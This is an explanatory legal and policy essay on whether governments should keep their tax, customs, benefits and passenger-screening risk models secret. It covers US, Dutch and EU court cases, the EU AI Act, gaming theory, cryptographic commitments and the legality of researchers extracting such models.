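Under section 6103(b)(2) of the US tax code, as printed on govinfo, no law requires the disclosure of the standards for selecting tax returns for audit if the Secretary of the Treasury determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement". The government therefore decides for itself whether disclosure would do harm. The protection also covers the data used to set the standards, which someone could use to train a similar model.

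The law followed a dispute over such data. In *Long v. U.S.*, the Ninth Circuit recounts that it had upheld an order to release tapes of tax data because the government had not shown a serious risk that anyone could identify individual taxpayers from them. The Supreme Court suspended the order, and Congress meanwhile added the sentence on audit standards to a tax act.

The protection extends to individual scores. In an e-mail published as the IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), a government lawyer concluded that the agency could withhold a taxpayer's DIF score in a lawsuit without claiming any further privilege. Some tax professionals claim to have worked out the main features of this secret audit score. If the formula is a weighted sum, each disclosed score would give an attacker one equation for the weights. But withholding the score also prevents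 a taxpayer who suspects it is wrong from checking it.

### A customs targeting system under Exemption 7(E)

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions. Exemption 7(E) covers law-enforcement records that would reveal techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions. It also covers records that would reveal guidelines for investigations or prosecutions, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to "risk circumvention of the law".

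The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, asked Customs and Border Protection for records on its Analytical Framework for Intelligence, a system for finding patterns and threats in the agency's data. In its brief, EPIC (2016) said the disputed records concerned "risk assessment" scores for US travellers. The judge initially ruled against the agency, finding that it had described the withheld material only by category, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Elec. Privacy and Info. Ctr. v. CBP* (2016).

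The agency then described the documents in more detail and won. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Customs and Border Protection* (2017), the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let it withhold 269 pages in whole or in part. The pages included screenshots, training materials with keyboard shortcuts, purchase orders for commercial databases, and lists of data sources. He called the standard "a relatively low bar". An agency only has to explain logically how disclosure might create a risk that someone circumvents the law, and even "the chance of a reasonably expected risk" is enough.

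None of these four categories was a model, a set of weights or a cut-off. A smuggler might learn from a purchase order which database officers search, but would need much more information to predict whom they will stop. The court didn't need to consider how much a smuggler could do with the information, so its ruling is no evidence that disclosure would have weakened the system.

The appeal court upheld the decision in August 2017. According to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. CBP* (2017), the court held that the exemption isn't limited to criminal investigations, which matters because most screening happens before anyone suspects a particular crime.

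US courts disagree about whether an agency that withholds a technique must show a risk that disclosure would help people break the law. The Department of Justice reports that in 2010 another appeal court, the Second Circuit, required this only for guidelines. Under that reading, techniques and procedures are exempt even if nobody could use them to break the law. *Whose Line Is It Anyway* (2021), a law-journal note, argues that the requirement should cover techniques and procedures too, because the broader exemption makes agencies less accountable.

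### The Dutch SyRI judgment

Europe's best-known case on a secret enforcement model concerns SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which the Dutch government used to find possible benefit and tax fraud. It linked personal data in up to 17 broad categories from different authorities and compared them with a risk model. A match could lead to a risk report on a person, which the government could keep for two years without telling them.

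NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, and other organisations challenged the system in court. The State said that the model assigned points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and left out anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. It refused to disclose the indicators or the cut-off because people could then adjust their behaviour. It also described the system as a simple decision tree without deep learning, but The Hague District Court (2020) could not verify this because the State had withheld the model from the judges too.

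The court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some interference with private life, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But it found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". People couldn't defend themselves against a risk report, and outsiders couldn't check whether the model discriminated. Discrimination was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas.

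The judgment doesn't require authorities to publish their models. The court rejected the claimants' request for disclosure, saying that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not create a duty to disclose the model. It objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards" to compensate for it. The existing safeguards were weak because the advisory body that reviewed proposed projects gave only non-binding advice, and its members represented organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

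The ruling also does not establish how much the secrecy achieved. Parliamentary papers had already given examples of indicators, such as registering several vehicles in a short time. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that a minister warned in 2018 that offenders could adapt if the government published the models, but it argues that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess.

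### What airline passengers may learn

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union later described more precisely who should see a selection rule. The case concerns a directive under which airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit. The unit compares the data with databases and with predetermined criteria for terrorism and serious crime, and staff review each match before passing it on.

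The judges set out different levels of access:

- A passenger affected by a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. At this stage, the authority doesn't have to reveal the criteria themselves.
- If the passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the operation of the programs. So must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.
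- The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria, and the national supervisory authority may audit them.

These levels protect the rule from casual queries but not from a determined litigant. A smuggler who saw the criteria in court could pass them on. But first someone would have to be affected by a decision, reveal their identity and bring a case, which is slower than sending a query.

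The judgment also restricts retraining as a defence against copying. According to the judges, the word "predetermined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Automatically retraining a model every night to make copies out of date would therefore be unlawful here. The authority must still review and update its criteria regularly, so it can change the rule as long as people control the changes. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the passage on self-learning systems as ambiguous and suggests that it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions.

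The judges accepted the screening of all flights between the EU and other countries partly because exempting certain passengers or places of origin would let people avoid the checks. For flights within the EU, however, they allowed blanket screening only in response to a real terrorist threat. Otherwise a government must choose particular routes, airports or travel patterns, even though someone who learned its choice could fly another way. The effect of blanket screening on privacy outweighed the benefit of closing that gap.

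### An explanation in place of an algorithm

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

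The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might meet the duty by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can reveal much more to an attacker than a bare label. A vague statement that a higher income would have helped reveals less than an exact threshold, and the judgment rules out neither.

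A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. So a judge may see the whole model while the customer sees only part of the explanation.

The ruling has limited reach for customs and tax. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so an importing company can't use it to ask why officers opened its container. Governments can also restrict GDPR rights by law to protect tax collection and official inspections, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. An inspection that an officer decides on may not count as an automated decision.

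### Security and explanations in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act includes duties both to protect AI systems and to explain decisions made with them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against attacks, including "confidentiality attacks", a term that fits model extraction. It also covers inputs designed to make a model err, which include many forms of evasion. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

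These duties need not conflict, because an authority can name the main reasons for a decision without giving exact feature contributions. Article 86 also allows exceptions under EU or national law.

The public register of high-risk systems also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Authorities register these systems in a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Dutch customs entry in the national Algorithm Register is more open, since anyone can see that the system uses if-then-else rules.

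Many customs and tax models may fall outside these duties. Under Recital 59 of the Act, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. Recitals guide interpretation and are not rules, but this one suggests that a model for choosing which containers to inspect would usually be exempt. Police models for assessing the risk that someone will offend and systems for deciding who is entitled to public benefits can both be high-risk.

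The main duties aren't yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives these dates. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, and it is less clear whether anyone can rely on it before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

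### The case for keeping the rule secret

Honest importers need to know customs law, which is public, but not which violations officers expect to find. Determined smugglers gain most from knowing the selection rule, because they know what they have to hide and can pay experts to adjust the paperwork. Publishing the rule therefore helps honest importers least, though they are most of the people it is meant to help.

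A disclosed rule also takes time to replace. In the earlier example, a model catches 100 frauds a week while it is secret and 60 once fraudsters know it. If a replacement takes six months to build and test, about 1,040 more frauds go undetected in that time. Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas an authority that keeps a rule secret today can still publish it next year.

This is a good argument for caution, but it assumes that fraudsters can act on what they learn and that the rule would otherwise stay secret.

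### When people can game a rule

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg argue that harmful gaming is possible in fewer situations than authorities tend to claim. To game a rule, a person has to know enough about the features it uses, be able to change them, and find the change worth making. The features must also measure the conduct poorly enough that the person can change them without changing the conduct.

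Publishing some of a model's indicators would probably help fraudsters more than publishing others. In the published SyRI examples, a fraudster could easily get around the vehicle indicator by putting the next vehicle in a relative's name. Another indicator was a bank account with savings that the tax office knew about and the municipality did not. That is harder to hide, because the account is already in the government's files. A single decision about secrecy for the whole model therefore makes little sense.

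Cofone and Strandburg also doubt that authorities are the right judges of when secrecy is justified. A customs office counts the revenue it loses to fraud, but honest importers bear most of the burden of mistaken inspections, so the office will tend to prefer more secrecy than is good for society. The US tax statute does little to correct this because it lets the Treasury decide whether there would be harm.

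Some gaming is useful. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) assesses gaming by its effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. Suppose a model flags honest importers who describe their goods as "parts". Importers who learn this and write "brake pads" instead are changing the input to get a better result, but they also make the model more accurate. The same knowledge could help a smuggler choose a convincing description. If only large firms can afford advisers who know what to write, small firms will face more inspections for equally honest trade. Secrecy doesn't prevent that inequality, because large firms have more past inspections to learn from.

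### When announcing the rule deters more

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether police should announce which roads they patrol. The answer depends on how strongly an unannounced patrol deters drivers.

A customs version has ten equally large product groups, and officers can inspect everything in only one. A smuggler gains €1,000 from a shipment that gets through and loses a certain amount if caught.

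| Loss if caught | Expected result if the group is secret | Groups deterred, secret | Groups deterred, announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | +€400 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| €12,000 | −€300 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With the smaller loss, a 10% risk deters nobody, so the office does better by announcing the group and making the risk there certain. With the larger loss, a 10% risk deters smuggling everywhere, and an announcement would remove nine tenths of that deterrence. Secrecy is therefore most useful when punishment is severe relative to the gain from smuggling.

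The example assumes that smugglers can't switch products. If they can, announcing the group merely moves them to the other nine. Italian firms could not escape their revenue thresholds so easily, which may help explain why disclosure raised their declared revenue.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Accountability doesn't always require an authority to publish its rules. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues propose using cryptography to show that an authority applied the same rule to everyone, while keeping the rule itself secret.

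1. Before making any decisions, the authority publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the rule and a long random key. The code reveals nothing about the rule, but the authority can't later present a different rule that matches it. The key is essential. If the rule were just a price threshold between €0 and €100 in whole euros, anyone could compute the 101 possible codes and see which one matched.
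2. For each decision, the authority provides a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces a checker that the committed rule produced the result, and reveals nothing else.
3. For random inspections, the authority also commits to a secret number. It later combines this with a public number that it can't control, such as the result of a lottery draw. A checker can then confirm that officers didn't choose a particular importer and call it chance.

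One question in the SyRI case was whether the State was describing its system correctly. These proofs would have answered it if the State had committed to a rule and proved the relevant facts about it. They don't show that a rule is fair, since an authority can apply a discriminatory rule consistently. To establish fairness, a court or auditor would have to examine the rule or demand proof of a specific property. The method also offers no protection against extraction, because the importer still sees who gets inspected.

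### Extraction by researchers

The methods that help people evade enforcement can also help people who suspect discrimination. Researchers have partly reconstructed COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, from records of US defendants. Whether such work is legal depends mainly on how the researcher obtains the model's outputs.

If a company offers its model online, its terms of service may forbid fake accounts, automated queries or reverse engineering. A researcher who breaks them may lose the account and face a claim for breach of contract. In the United States, it was long unclear whether breaking the terms was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a federal court held that merely violating the sites' terms would not be a crime under the Act.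 The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone who may access information doesn't violate the Act by doing so for an improper purpose. Getting past a technical barrier, such as by using another person's password, is still legally risky.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy may not cover tests for discrimination, which aren't clearly security research. In the EU, the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to criminalise unauthorised access that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. National laws can go further.

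Trade secret law is a limited obstacle to model extraction, because US federal law and the EU's 2016 directive generally allow people to learn a secret by reverse engineering, though a contract may forbid it. A vendor can still refuse to hand over the model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores even though the vendor kept its weighting secret, but required written warnings about the scores' limits.

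For customs and tax models, the main obstacle is that the queries are official declarations, and making a false one is generally an offence, whatever the motive. A researcher therefore can't invent 1,000 importers to see which ones the model flags. They can ask real importers to share their inspection records, or request the authority's own data under a freedom of information law, but neither route lets them choose the inputs. These legal limits restrict researchers more reliably than smugglers, who are already breaking the law and have less reason to respect them.

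### Between full secrecy and publication

An independent auditor can avoid this problem by testing the model directly. In an afternoon, the auditor could run 100,000 invented declarations that differ only in the country of origin, without delaying any goods. In 2018, the Dutch party D66 drafted a motion calling for a technical audit of SyRI if publication was impossible, but never put it to a vote. An audit reassures outsiders only if the auditor is independent and can force changes, and the SyRI advisory body met neither condition. Giving auditors full access also increases the number of people who could leak the model.

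Authorities can also publish the features without their weights. People can then object to the use of nationality or neighbourhood, for instance, and correct wrong data about themselves. The list gives an attacker little help in copying a model with 5,000 coefficients, but it reveals most of what is secret about a rule with one price threshold. It also can't reveal discrimination caused by a combination of harmless-looking features.

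Delayed publication gives researchers the complete model once the authority has stopped using it. They can then measure how it treated different groups, though too late to help the people it has already affected. How long to wait depends on how much the model has changed. If the new version makes the same decision as the old one on 99% of declarations, publishing the old one gives everyone a copy of the new one with 99% fidelity. An authority could check this agreement before each release, especially on the declarations that the new version flags.
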